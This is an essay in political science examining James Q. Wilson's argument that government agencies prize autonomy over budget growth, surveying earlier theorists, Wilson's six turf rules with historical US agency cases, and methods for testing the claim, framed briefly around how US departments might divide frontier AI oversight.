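# James Q. Wilson's claim that government agencies prize autonomy over size, tested on older cases and on frontier AI

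## Agencies, turf and the image of the empire-building bureaucrat

James Q. Wilson (1931–2012) was an American political scientist who spent much of his career studying how police officers, federal investigators and regulators do their jobs. In his book *Bureaucracy*, Wilson (1989) argued that the heads of government agencies usually care more about autonomy than about making their agencies bigger. *Autonomy* is an agency's freedom to decide how it does its work, and it depends on undisputed control of its tasks and a shared sense among the staff of what those tasks are. An agency's jurisdiction, or *turf* in Washington slang, is the set of tasks it has the recognised right to perform.

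The claim matters because it changes what one should expect when a new problem turns up. If agencies mainly want to grow, several of them will compete for any new task that comes with money. If Wilson is right, an agency will fight for a task that fits what its staff already do, and will try to avoid one that doesn't, even a well-funded one. In 2026 the US government faced such a problem in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, whose risks fall to the departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security at once. (An agency has no wishes of its own, of course. "The agency wants" is shorthand for what its officials press for, and they don't all press for the same thing.)

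### Where tasks, money and oversight come from

Most federal agencies get their tasks from a statute that creates the agency or gives an existing one a new duty. The statute's wording limits what the agency may do. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, gives the example of the Reclamation Act of 1902, which created the US Reclamation Service to develop water for irrigation. The act gave the service no authority over flood control, although a dam that stores water for farms can also hold back a flood.

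Presidents also assign tasks. Harry Truman set up the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, by a secret memorandum in 1952, without a vote in Congress. A task assigned only by a president's order is less secure than one assigned by statute, because the next president can withdraw the order. Much of the remaining division of tasks rests on custom. If an agency has done a job for thirty years, other agencies tend to respect its claim to that job, even where the law is vague.

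Agencies get their money from Congress, mostly a year at a time. Wilson compared the Department of Defense with General Motors. The company raises capital by selling shares, issuing bonds or keeping its earnings, and it opens and closes plants largely as it chooses. The department depends on an annual appropriation (a law that releases a stated sum for stated purposes), pays salaries that Congress sets, and closes bases under congressional scrutiny. A few public bodies control their own money. Ellison points to the Los Angeles water board, which kept its revenue in a separate fund and could spend it without approval from the mayor or the city council. In Congress, one set of committees writes the laws that assign duties and another decides on the money, so an agency can have a legal duty and almost no money to carry it out.

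Agencies also answer to several authorities at once. The president appoints department heads with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them. In *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975), Wilson recounts that the first Congress nearly withheld the power of dismissal. The Senate split equally on the question, and Vice President John Adams cast the deciding vote. Wilson thought the departments might have become dependent on the legislature if Adams had voted the other way. Congress still kept plenty of influence. Its committees call officials to testify and its auditors examine agencies' accounts, while White House budget staff review agencies' funding requests and judges hear suits against them. In The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*, John DiIulio, Wilson's student and later his co-author, quotes Wilson's view that the interest groups and subcommittees around a modern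 agency behave more like competing critics than loyal allies.

This arrangement allows shared jurisdiction, in which two or more agencies have the right or the duty to perform the same task. Congress writes laws one problem at a time, and it often gives a duty to one agency without removing a similar duty from another. In competition law, for example, the Justice Department had enforced the Sherman Act against monopolies since 1890 when Congress created a second enforcer, the Federal Trade Commission, in 1914. Either agency can challenge a merger, and by custom their officials divide the cases largely according to which agency has more expertise in the industry. Shared jurisdiction can also arise without a new law, when a new technology affects work that several agencies already do.

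### The belief that agencies always want more

The popular image of the bureaucrat is an empire builder who always wants another programme and the staff to run it. *Bureaucratic politics*, an Auburn University reference entry for students, gives the standard version, in which each bureau continually strives for the largest budget and staff it can get while also protecting its freedom of decision. Politicians of both parties have talked in much the same way. The reasoning is that more government means more bureaucracy, so the only cure for bad bureaucracy is less government. davekasten, a policy consultant who reviewed Wilson's book on the forum LessWrong, traces this assumption back at least to Bill Clinton's declaration in 1996 that the era of big government was over.

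Scholars also took this picture seriously. In *"Imperialism" in Bureaucracy* (1966), Matthew Holden called the struggle between agencies over jurisdiction a compelling subject, but granted that there was no systematic data on it. The best-known academic form of the belief is Niskanen's economic model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). Niskanen assumed that officials maximise their bureau's total budget because their salary, power, reputation and even ease of management all rise with it.

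The growth hypothesis holds that agencies mainly seek larger budgets, more staff and more responsibilities. It is plausible, because more money pays for promotions and lets even an agency head who cares only about the public do more of what he or she thinks the public needs. But Ellison objects that a new responsibility brings oversight from the committees and interest groups that care about it, so officials may end up with a larger budget and less say over how they spend it. This does not refute the growth hypothesis, since officials might accept the extra supervision in return for the money, but it leaves open how often they will do so.

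### Selznick, Downs and Halperin

Wilson was not the first to doubt that agencies seek size. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the sociologist Philip Selznick distinguished organisations from institutions. An organisation, in his sense, is a tool that its owners can redesign or scrap when they find a better one. It becomes an institution as its members come to value it for more than the technical job it does. They develop particular skills and habits, and a view of what sort of body they belong to. Selznick thought a leader's main work was to define and protect this character, and he understood autonomy as enough independence for a group to form and keep a distinctive identity.

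Wilson adopted that idea almost unchanged. It explains why officials might see a new task as a threat even when money comes with it. The task may require people with other skills and loyalties, and the staff may no longer agree on what the agency is for. Selznick does not measure identity or estimate how much money officials would give up to keep it. He was also writing about organisations in general, including private firms, so Wilson had to add an account of the peculiar position of a government agency, with its annual appropriation and many overseers.

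In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Anthony Downs (1964), an economist and consultant to the RAND Corporation, supposed that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time, and he sorted them by what they want. Climbers seek more power, income and prestige. Conservers want to keep what they have and so resist change. The other three types mix self-interest with loyalty to something larger. Zealots are loyal to a narrow policy, advocates to a whole organisation, and statesmen to the nation.

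From this, Downs hypothesised that each bureau tries to "stake out, defend, and expand" a territory of policy related to its function. The boundaries never settle, because what one bureau does affects the work of others, so officials struggle continually over the areas where territories overlap. Downs thought these fights could be rational, even though they look like petty jealousy, because a bureau's environment is less predictable when its neighbours make decisions without consulting it. Officials might avoid the fights by drawing up policies too narrow for the problem, or by ignoring other bureaus whose policies affect their own, but he thought neither was good for the public.

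Downs set out the full theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). There he pictured all the matters on which government might act as a "policy space" and divided it, from the standpoint of any one bureau, into five zones:

| Zone | The bureau's position there |
|---|---|
| Heartland | It alone decides policy |
| Interior fringe | It dominates, but others have some influence |
| No-man's-land | Several bodies have influence and none dominates |
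| Periphery | Another body dominates, but the bureau has some influence |
| Alien territory | It has no influence |

The scheme is helpful because it treats turf as a matter of degree. For example, a bureau can be secure in its heartland but face constant trouble two zones away.

Downs, though, is an awkward forerunner for Wilson. His hypothesis includes the word "expand", and he also held that bureaus widen the scope of their functions as they age. Ellison therefore lists him among the theorists of growth, on the opposite side from Wilson. Downs's conservers, officials who want security and convenience, raise a different problem. An agency run by them would turn down unfamiliar work much as Wilson predicts, but for reasons unrelated to mission or identity. Anyone crediting Wilson's explanation for a refusal must therefore also consider plain caution.

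Morton Halperin, who had served in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, came closest to what Wilson would later argue. With Leslie Gelb he published a newspaper article, *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (1972), on how officials get their way in foreign policy. They wrote that much of what a president does makes sense only once one sees that officials pursue organisational, personal and domestic political interests alongside their own beliefs about what is right. One of their examples is the planned invasion of Cuba in 1961. Two senior CIA officials, Allen Dulles and Richard Bissell, stressed the operation's secrecy to persuade President Kennedy to exclude most experts from the discussion, including experts within the CIA. Gelb and Halperin use the episode to show how officials win approval, but it also shows how a small group can keep control of a task by limiting who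 knows about it.

Halperin observed in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that agencies are often ready to accept less money with greater control over it rather than more money with less control. Wilson used the armed services as an example. According to davekasten's review, the cases in *Bureaucracy* include services that took lower budgets in exchange for less supervision by the Pentagon. Niskanen's model has trouble explaining this trade, because in the model a bigger budget makes an agency easier to manage, and these officials find the opposite. Halperin's idea is the easiest of the three earlier ones to check, because he identifies two things that officials want and predicts which they will give up. Its weakness is that his subject was defence and foreign policy, and a military service with an enormous budget can be choosy in a way that a small civilian office can't.

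### Wilson and the making of *Bureaucracy*

Outside political science, people mostly know Wilson for the "broken windows" theory of crime, which holds that tolerating minor disorder invites worse offences. He was a conservative, served on federal task forces (mainly under Republican presidents), held endowed chairs at Harvard and elsewhere, and became president of the American Political Science Association in 1991. His work on agencies grew out of close comparison, beginning, according to DiIulio, with a 1968 book on the police in eight communities. *The Investigators* (1978) compared the FBI with the Drug Enforcement Administration, and by then he was already arguing that autonomy matters more to agencies than growth. He then edited a volume of case studies on regulators and used its last chapter to attack theorists who explained regulators' behaviour as budget-maximising. At Harvard he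 had to teach the old course in public administration. He found the subject deadly boring and renamed the course "Bureaucracy", partly to irritate the faculty.

Wilson's 1989 book draws on studies of many agencies, including the armed forces, the CIA, the Social Security Administration, the Forest Service, the Postal Service, prisons and schools. The review by FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education, lists its six parts as Organizations, Operators, Managers, Executives, Context and Change. Three of those parts correspond to levels of staff. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) explains that operators do the front-line work and form the agency's culture by how they do it, managers stand between operators and the political world, and executives guard the turf. Wilson's claim about autonomy is therefore mainly about executives, although they are largely guarding the operators'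 idea of the job.

Wilson's book contains no formal theory. He called it "primarily descriptive", a phrase quoted in Reason's review, and warned at the start that it "is not very theoretical, neither is it very practical". In the preface he also expressed "grave doubts" that anything worth calling organisation theory would ever exist. He thought agencies differed too much, and their officials responded to too many things at once (workload, colleagues' expectations, their own convictions), to be treated as maximisers of a single quantity.

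Wilson did not object to theory as such, and he accepted rational-choice explanations of crime. When DiIulio once asked him why he rejected them for civil servants, Wilson replied that a good theory has to be true to what is most essential in the behaviour it covers. Self-interest explained why career criminals break the law, but not why most career officials work hard to carry it out.

Wilson's claim is harder to test than Niskanen's model, which is crude but makes clear predictions. Wilson gives no rule for when the wish for autonomy will outweigh the wish for money, so a reader who finds an agency expanding wherever it can cannot tell whether it refutes him or is an exception he would have allowed. davekasten, who admires Wilson's book, calls it "kinda useless for academics" largely for this reason. Wilson also chose his own cases and drew from them both the claim about autonomy and six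 rules for executives who want to keep their autonomy, so the cases can illustrate the claim but can't independently test it.

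## Wilson's argument and his six rules for keeping autonomy

Wilson makes his case in "Turf", the tenth chapter of *Bureaucracy*. He begins with executives who turned away money or work, then explains that they were protecting their agencies' autonomy. He gives six rules for protecting it and ends with the problems that executives cause for the rest of the government when they follow them.

### The two parts of autonomy

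Selznick's idea of autonomy combined independence with identity, and Wilson separated the two. Independence, the external part, means having "few or no bureaucratic rivals and a minimum of political constraints" from above, in the words Ellison quotes from the chapter. Identity, the internal part, means that the staff share an understanding of the agency's central tasks and approve of that understanding. Approval is a separate condition because people can understand their job and still dislike it.

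An agency can have one part without the other. The National Archives spent decades inside the General Services Administration, which had few rivals in buying supplies and managing buildings for the federal government. But its archivists and property managers had little in common, and the archivists pressed for a separate agency until Congress gave them one in the mid-1980s. Marines, by contrast, don't doubt what the Marine Corps is for, but the Army fights on land too, and after the Second World War Army leaders proposed to shrink the Corps.

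Autonomy is a matter of degree. Wilson thought that nearly all agencies followed Congress's mandates closely. Agencies differ in how many outsiders can interfere with the way they carry out those mandates.

The internal part of autonomy, a shared understanding of the agency's task, also has to hold at every level of the staff. The Regulatory Review uses Wilson's division into operators, managers and executives to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals in the rocket motors fail. NASA's managers worried that more delays would spoil the shuttle's reputation as a reliable space truck, and they rejected the warning. The top executives never heard it. NASA was secure externally, because no other American agency launched astronauts. One reading of the accident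 is that NASA's people didn't agree on whether the shuttle was an experimental craft or a delivery service.

### Why executives guard it

A government executive mostly can't pay people more to work harder, as a company director can. Wilson explains that an agency may not keep its surplus for the benefit of its members, may not move money and people around as its managers see fit, and must serve goals that somebody else chose. The executive must therefore rely on the staff's attachment to the work. "Bureaucrats have preferences," Wilson writes. "Among them is the desire to do the job." This makes a shared mission very valuable to an executive, because it motivates people whom he or she can neither reward much nor easily dismiss.

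A rival agency makes the executive's job harder. The executive has to consult its officials, who may claim credit for a success or offer Congress a cheaper version of the same service. Somebody also has to monitor which agency does what, which takes time away from the agency's actual work.

Extra overseers also constrain an agency in another way. FEE's *Book Review* (1991) cites Wilson's example of an Army procurement official, whose obvious job is to buy the best weapons. But the law also requires support for small firms, American-made goods, work for prisoners and protection of the environment. Each added requirement gives some outsider grounds for complaint. Managers learn to worry more about process than about results, and decisions that a junior official could have made move up to headquarters. An executive who takes on a new programme must also meet all the requirements that Congress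 attaches to it.

Mixed missions do harm by changing what staff work on. Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to prevent both workplace accidents and workplace disease. Preventing accidents turned out to be much easier. An unguarded machine is easy to see and to write a rule against, but if a worker develops cancer fifteen years after starting at a chemical plant, nobody can be sure what caused it. As davekasten notes, inspectors concentrated on minor safety violations that were easy to write up, at the expense of more serious health hazards. Wilson thought this pattern was general and that work with measurable results tends to drive out work without them. The OSHA case supports only part of his argument, though. It shows how one half of a mixed mission suffers, but it can't show that the executives would have turned that half down, because OSHA had both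 jobs from the start.

### More than money, or at least as much?

Wilson put the claim most strongly in *The Investigators* (1978). In the passage Ellison quotes, he describes the dominant motive as "the desire for autonomy, and not for large budgets, new powers, or additional employees". Taken literally, this ranks autonomy above money in every or nearly every case.

*Bureaucracy* is more careful than the 1978 claim. In the chapter "Turf", Wilson grants that executives prefer a large budget to a small one, other things being equal. They seldom are, because a larger budget tends to bring more complicated tasks, more rivals and more constraints. This supports a weaker statement, that executives value autonomy at least as much as resources and will often give up money to keep it, but it doesn't show that they always choose autonomy over money. The book's subject index, which a Chinese website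 reproduces under the title *主题词索引*, sounds closer to the 1978 claim, since it lists the chapter's opening pages under a "preference for" autonomy "over money".

Suppose Congress offers an agency a task worth a tenth of its budget, on condition that it shares the task with another department. If autonomy always comes first, the executive refuses, and one clear acceptance counts against Wilson. If the executive merely values autonomy at least as much as money, either answer could fit, depending on how much independence the agency would lose by sharing. Nobody has a unit for comparing lost independence with dollars. Francis Rourke, a political scientist whose framework Ellison revised, had the same problem when he tried to weigh one source of an agency's power against another. The weaker claim is easier to believe because it allows either answer, but that also makes it harder to refute. It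 would still be wrong if executives regularly accepted large losses of control for small sums.

Money and autonomy also overlap. In *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon argue that an autonomous agency needs goals of its own and the capacity to achieve them. Its goals must be differentiated, meaning not simply taken from politicians or lobbyists, and cohesive, meaning shared by the staff. Capacity consists of internal resources and freedom from external constraints. Wilson's shared understanding of tasks is close to their cohesion, and his rivals and overseers are external constraints, but he leaves out resources. If Caughey and colleagues are right to include them, an executive who asks for more money may be trying to make the agency more independent, for instance by hiring experts it would otherwise borrow from another department.

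### The six rules

Wilson drew his rules from what successful executives had done, so they serve as both advice and predictions. They assume that executives have some say over their agencies' tasks, which isn't obvious. Congress legally decides those tasks, and The Regulatory Review quotes a passage of *The Investigators* in which Wilson himself denied that what agencies do can be "chosen, defined, revised, or discarded" at a leader's wish. But new laws often give work to existing agencies, whose officials help shape those laws. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist whose work Caughey and colleagues build on, made this point against models in which politicians design an agency from scratch and then give it instructions.

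The first rule is to seek out tasks that nobody else performs. An executive who takes on such a task has no rival to displace, and after some years custom protects the claim. Wilson discusses the CIA's covert operations in his pages on winning autonomy, and their history fits the rule quite well. In 1947 President Truman's advisers wanted secret propaganda directed against the Soviet Union. The secretary of state, George Marshall, didn't want his department to run it, because exposure would have discredited American diplomacy. The National Security Council gave the work to the CIA, then a few months old. Under this rule, one would expect new agencies to look for jobs that nobody is doing and take them on before others hire the staff to compete.

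Wilson next advises executives to fight any organisation that tries to perform their agency's tasks. Even a clumsy rival gives the president and Congress somewhere else to send the work. In the same pages he discusses the FBI and the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency that Franklin Roosevelt set up in 1942. The FBI already ran American intelligence work in Latin America, and its director, J. Edgar Hoover, kept the OSS out. If agencies follow this rule, they will fiercely resist even a small incursion, because it sets a precedent. An executive who wanted a bigger agency would fight just as hard, so a turf war by itself is poor evidence for Wilson's claim.

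The third rule, which protects the internal part of autonomy, is to avoid tasks that differ much from the core mission. People hired for unfamiliar work will want their own career ladder, and if they don't get one they may tell Congress that the agency is neglecting its duty. Wilson's best-known example is Hoover's reluctance to take on drug cases. This rule is where Wilson's account differs most from the growth hypothesis. If Congress imposes the task anyway, one would expect the agency's leaders to put it in a separate unit, staff it with people whose careers have stalled, and look for someone else to take it over.

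Wilson also tells executives to be wary of joint ventures. His discussion of interagency task forces covers the FBI and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and maintains waterways. Both had a strong sense of mission, so they had more to lose by mixing their staff with other agencies'. On a task force, staff may take direction from outsiders with different habits, and one partner's blunder can embarrass everyone. The rule predicts that agencies will cooperate half-heartedly, sending junior people to meetings, withholding their best information, and insisting on leading any venture they can't avoid. Two agencies that must work in the same field will prefer to divide the work by written agreement rather than set up a joint office.

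Wilson's fifth rule is to avoid tasks that would create divided or hostile constituencies. A constituency here is an outside group that cares about the agency's work and will speak up about it in the legislature. Wilson mentions the Wyoming Fish and Game Department in discussing this rule. A department of that kind will draw complaints whatever its head decides, because hunters want elk to be plentiful and ranchers want elk kept off their hay.

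A single grateful constituency helps an agency keep its autonomy. Wilson thought that agencies wanted clear supporters, such as pensioners for the Social Security Administration, because politicians hesitate to interfere with a programme whose users will defend it. An executive who wants such support will avoid, for example, any duty to police the groups the agency serves.

Caughey and colleagues warn that agencies often escape politicians' control only by becoming dependent on an interest group. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation for power and regional development, won local support in the 1930s under the slogan of "grass-roots democracy". Selznick found that established farm interests had gained a strong hold over its agricultural programmes. The authority was safer from Washington but hardly autonomous as Selznick defined the term.

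The last rule is to avoid learned vulnerabilities, the risks that past scandals have taught an agency to fear. The Food and Drug Administration, which Wilson discusses elsewhere in the book, illustrates the rule. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred Americans, and around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad. Congress tightened the drug laws after each disaster. If the agency approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified. If it delays a good one, people also suffer, but few of them ever learn that the delay harmed them. Officials therefore have more to fear from a hasty approval than from a slow one. The rule predicts that executives will avoid any task that resembles the agency's last disaster, or add excessive procedure to it, even if it lies well inside the core mission.

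Career staff may well remember a scandal that their political superiors have shrugged off. The House of Representatives held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt after a long inquiry into how the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had let guns reach Mexican drug cartels. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* complains that this made no apparent difference to his career. The bureau's acting director fared worse, since the Justice Department moved him to another post.

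### Where the rules pull apart

Wilson doesn't rank his rules, and few tasks satisfy all of them. It helps to ask how close a new task is to the agency's core mission and whether anyone else already performs it.

| | Nobody else performs it | Others already perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the core mission | Seek it | Fight for sole control, or settle for a fixed boundary |
| Far from the core mission | Unclear: the ground is free, but the staff may reject the work | Avoid it |

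Covert operations in 1947 are an unclear case. No other agency had claimed them, but they were far from the CIA's original job of pulling together intelligence from other departments, and its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, had doubts about taking them on. Within a few years secret operations took up most of the agency's money, and the officers who ran them regarded them as its real work. A core mission can change this way more easily in a young agency, where the staff haven't yet settled what the job is, than in one with decades of habit, such as Hoover's FBI. Perhaps, then, young agencies give more weight to finding unclaimed tasks, and old ones to keeping their tasks alike. This is a guess from two cases, and Wilson doesn't make it.

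Satellite reconnaissance was close to the core work of both the CIA and the Air Force. Wilson advises agencies to fight for their own tasks and avoid joint ventures, so by his rules each should have tried to drive the other out and refused to share. Neither could win, and in 1961 they agreed to run the satellites through a joint National Reconnaissance Office, at first with a director from each side. They went on quarrelling over it for years. Wilson's rules predict the quarrel reasonably well, but not what each agency would get in the settlement.

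A joint venture can even add to autonomy when one official has authority in both agencies, though few officials do. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear submarine fleet, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and he used his authority in one to get around objections in the other.

Giving away a task can be dangerous for an agency even when the task lies outside its core work. The State Department's diplomats make their careers by reporting and negotiating, but the department also manages the construction and security of embassies, a case Wilson discusses in "Turf". Under the rule about distant tasks, the department should have been glad to hand this work to someone else. One likely reason it kept the work is that whoever builds and guards an embassy has considerable influence over what diplomats can do inside.

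An agency can also lose more independence by refusing a task than by accepting it. Ellison recounts a 1979 study of the Army Corps of Engineers by Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber. After the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, the Corps adopted environmental goals, reorganised itself and let citizens take part in its decisions. These changes were far removed from building dams and brought hostile environmentalists into the process, so they seem to go against Wilson's rules. But open resistance might have led Congress and the courts to interfere with the dams themselves. Ellison concludes that the Corps changed to keep its autonomy, and its central task of developing water resources survived, though some projects were delayed or modified. The explanation is believable, but if refusing a task and accepting it both count as guarding autonomy, the theory needs a way to predict which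 an agency will do.

All six rules also assume that executives want as much autonomy as they can get. Harnly (2024), in *More Isn't Always Better*, examined three disputes between the executive branch and Congress over the Air Force: the proposed retirement of the A-10 attack aircraft, the creation of the Space Force, and the repeal of the ban on women flying in combat. Scholars of civil-military relations generally expect a military service to gain freedom from such disputes by playing one side off against the other. Harnly found that the Air Force did not reliably do so. Congress blocked the retirement of the A-10, for instance, although the Air Force and the Obama administration both wanted it. In one instance the service preferred less latitude in carrying out a policy. This counts against Wilson's assumption but does not refute it. Harnly measures autonomy by whether the service got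 the policy it favoured and how freely it could implement the one it was given, which has more to do with political superiors than with rivals or a shared mission. A firm order on a controversial matter is also attractive because it leaves somebody else to take the blame.

### Why guarded turf makes coordination hard

Coordination means getting agencies to adjust their work to one another. An executive who follows Wilson's rules sees a request to coordinate as an invitation to a joint venture with people who may want the agency's tasks. The executive can seldom refuse outright, but can agree without changing how the agency works.

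Committees of agencies therefore tend to work by unanimity. In a later chapter Wilson discusses the New York Interdepartmental Health and Hospital Council, which was meant to coordinate health agencies, and the book's index lists "Rule of Unanimity" for the same page. If every member must agree, no member can lose control of anything, and the committee can settle only matters that threaten nobody's turf.

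The Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the heads of the armed services, had a similar problem. For decades they gave the president collective advice, and each chief had good reason to block anything that hurt his own service. Officers on the joint staff depended on their own services for promotion. In 1986 Congress made the chairman the president's principal military adviser and tied promotion to the highest ranks to experience in joint posts. The promotion rule is more interesting from Wilson's point of view because it gave officers a personal reason to cooperate instead of simply ordering the services to do so.

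Wilson also traces the boards meant to direct the American economy in the Second World War. Between 1939 and 1942 Roosevelt created, in succession, the War Resources Board, the National Defense Advisory Commission, the Office of Production Management, the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board and the War Production Board. In 1943 he placed the Office of War Mobilization above them, under James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice who worked from the White House with a small staff. Historians usually rate it the most effective of the series. Byrnes spoke for the president and ran no production programme of his own, so the agencies had less reason to see him as a competitor. Few problems get that much presidential attention in peacetime. Wilson quotes Harold Seidman, a scholar of government organisation, who compared the quest for coordination with "the medieval search for the philosopher's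 stone".

Agencies that guard their turf are also hard to regulate. An environmental regulator can fine a company or take it to court, but when the polluter is another agency, the regulator usually has to negotiate or appeal to a busy president. Wilson thought that government therefore had more trouble regulating its own agencies than regulating private firms. His examples include the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Rocky Mountain Arsenal near Denver, which both the Army and Shell Oil had contaminated.

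Wilson did not regard all overlap as waste. He cites the political scientist Martin Landau, who argued that overlapping agencies can catch errors, much as backup computers do on the space shuttle. The comparison works only if the agencies share their results. The shuttle's computers exchanged theirs automatically, but an official worried about a rival has a reason to withhold them.

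## How to tell a wish for autonomy from a wish for growth

An official who withholds information from a rival agency may be protecting their own agency's independence or its next budget request, and an outsider usually can't tell which. Most turf fights are ambiguous in this way. Wilson's claim is testable only if officials who want autonomy sometimes act differently from officials who want a bigger agency, so a test has to start with choices where the two groups would differ.

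### Two readings and four kinds of offer

Wilson's 1978 claim, that officials give up size whenever control is at stake, is the strong reading of his view. His 1989 claim, that autonomy counts for at least as much as money, is the weak reading. The growth hypothesis, in Niskanen's simple form, is that officials choose whatever adds most to their agency's budget. Many people who accept the growth hypothesis would grant that officials also dislike interference. But the more weight they give to that dislike, the closer they come to the weak reading, and the dispute becomes one about how much each motive matters.

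The table below sorts new tasks by whether they belong to the core mission and whether the agency would have them alone, and it assumes that each comes with enough money to pay for it. (Without the money, even an empire builder would say no.)

| | The agency would have the task alone | The agency would share the task |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Wilson: seek it. Growth: seek it. | Wilson: press for sole control, and failing that prefer a small part with a clear boundary to a large joint one. Growth: press for sole control, and failing that take the largest part on offer. |
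| Not core | Wilson: unclear, though an old agency will probably resist. Growth: seek it. | Wilson: avoid it. Growth: seek it. |

An agency that wants autonomy and one that wants growth would both seek a core task they didn't have to share, so such a case can't show which motive is at work. In 1905 Gifford Pinchot was chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, while the nation's forest reserves belonged to the Department of the Interior. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) recounts how Pinchot quietly persuaded the House of Representatives to transfer the reserves to his own department, which infuriated the Speaker, Joseph Cannon. The transfer gave Pinchot a much bigger job and control of the work his foresters had trained for. Either motive would explain his campaign, and he may well have had both. Such cases do help test another rival to Wilson's claim, that officials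 are simply cautious, because officials who only wanted a quiet life would probably have left the forests where they were.

When several agencies want the same core task, both views predict a fight for sole control, and they differ only over what officials will settle for. The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which both build dams, negotiated several compromises over the Missouri Valley. Ellison notes that these agreements defined each agency's jurisdiction and made it harder for anyone to create a new water agency there. This seems to fit Wilson's claim, but the plan that Congress approved in 1944 included most of the projects that both agencies had proposed, so neither had to stay small to get a clear boundary.

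If officials refuse an unfamiliar task that nobody else performs, that counts against the growth hypothesis. If they accept it, Wilson can still explain the choice, because he predicts both that agencies avoid unfamiliar tasks and that they seek tasks nobody else performs. The best test is a well-funded task that is both unfamiliar and shared with other agencies, because Wilson predicts that officials will avoid it and the growth hypothesis predicts that they will want it. Even then, a refusal doesn't prove that autonomy was the reason. Senior officials may be cautious, or may prefer giving policy advice to running a payments office. It helps to know whether the same people were glad to take on difficult new work inside the core mission.

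### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agency has a budget of $200 million a year, and the White House offers it a choice of two new tasks, both close to its core mission. It can have $100 million a year for its part in a programme shared with three other agencies, or $20 million a year for a task that nobody else performs. The growth hypothesis predicts that its officials will choose the shared programme, which raises the budget by half instead of a tenth. The strong reading predicts that they will choose the $20 million task.

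The weak reading doesn't predict a choice until "at least as much" is defined in dollars. Suppose it means that officials value sole control of a task at no less than the money that comes with it. The agency's own $20 million task is then worth at least $40 million to them, and they should turn down any shared task that pays less than that. Above $40 million, they might choose either task. This rule is arbitrary, but it makes the weak reading testable. The next table keeps the agency's own task at $20 million and varies what the shared one pays.

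| The shared task pays the agency | Growth hypothesis | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Shared | Either | Own |
| $30 million | Shared | Own | Own |
| $15 million | Own | Own | Own |

If officials took the $100 million, they would refute only the strong reading, but if they took the $30 million, they would refute both. At $15 million everyone predicts the same choice, so if officials turn down a small shared task for a larger one of their own, that is no evidence for Wilson's claim.

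Who gets the money also matters. If the programme's total is $100 million and the four agencies split it equally, this agency receives $25 million. The growth hypothesis still predicts that officials will share, though they now gain only $5 million by doing so, and the weak reading predicts that they won't. A historian who knew only the programme's total cost could easily think that an agency that refused to share had given up far more than $5 million.

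Now suppose the White House offers the agency the whole $100 million programme to run alone. Officials would accept whether they cared more about size or control, because the offer gives them both, so accepting wouldn't show which they preferred. Even a long list of agencies that have grown therefore doesn't count against Wilson unless some of them gave up control in order to grow.

Real offers seldom come in pairs, and the officials who receive them bargain. An agency head who tells a congressional committee that she doesn't want a programme may be holding out for more money. A refusal is more convincing if the money was really available and officials gave the same reasons in private as in public. It is more convincing still if they kept trying to get rid of the task after they were given it.

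### Inferring the motive from the behaviour

A common objection to Wilson is that his explanation is circular. Suppose a historian says that officials refused a task because they wanted autonomy, but the refusal is the historian's only evidence that they wanted autonomy. Then no refusal could count against the explanation.

Ellison's attempt to make Wilson's idea systematic doesn't quite avoid the problem. He took Rourke's scheme for explaining agencies' power and replaced power with autonomy. In Ellison's version, an agency's autonomy depends on its expertise and outside supporters, and on how well its leadership and the spirit of its staff help it use them. He derived seven hypotheses, including that an agency is more likely to keep its autonomy if one profession dominates its decisions. He collected no data to test them, and illustrated them with other scholars' case studies, many about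 water agencies.

Ellison looked for autonomy in three kinds of behaviour: avoiding control by elected officials, resisting other agencies that try to take tasks away, and avoiding unwanted functions. But a wish for autonomy is supposed to explain these behaviours. Ellison had criticised Rourke for using influence to explain influence, and his own indicators come close to the same fault. They can also mislead about how much autonomy an agency has, because a weak agency under constant attack will resist often, while one so secure that nobody challenges it may not resist at all. A better standard, which he gives in a footnote, is whether the agency's political, legal and fiscal autonomy stayed unaltered. An observer can check that without knowing how officials behaved, although it shows only whether they kept their independence, not how badly they wanted it.

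In a 2019 draft of their paper, Caughey and colleagues listed ways to measure each part of their definition of autonomy. To find out whether staff share a mission, a researcher can survey them, see how long they stay, and check whether the agency promotes its leaders from within. To find out how free the agency is, a researcher can count the other bodies with overlapping missions, or the agency's decisions that courts and politicians have overturned. The draft doesn't apply these measures to any agency.

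The political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins raised a difficulty with measuring autonomy. If politicians never overrule an agency, this may be because they can't, or because its officials always do what the politicians want. A count of overturned decisions would give both kinds of agency the same score. Testing Wilson's claim raises a further problem, because the proposed list of autonomy measures includes an agency's total budget and the share of its budget requests that Congress grants. Big agencies would score higher on autonomy partly because they are big. A researcher who wants to know whether officials trade money for autonomy has to measure the two separately.

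Other scholars define autonomy more narrowly. Bersch and Fukuyama (2023), in *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, treat it as the degree of discretion that politicians should grant to officials, and they say that measuring it still needs more theoretical work. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a study of Brazilian officials from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, distinguishes between independence from politicians and discretion under laws and rules. Both approaches are sensible, but they leave out rival agencies, which are half of what Wilson's executives worry about, so an agency could score well on either and still share every task with other agencies.

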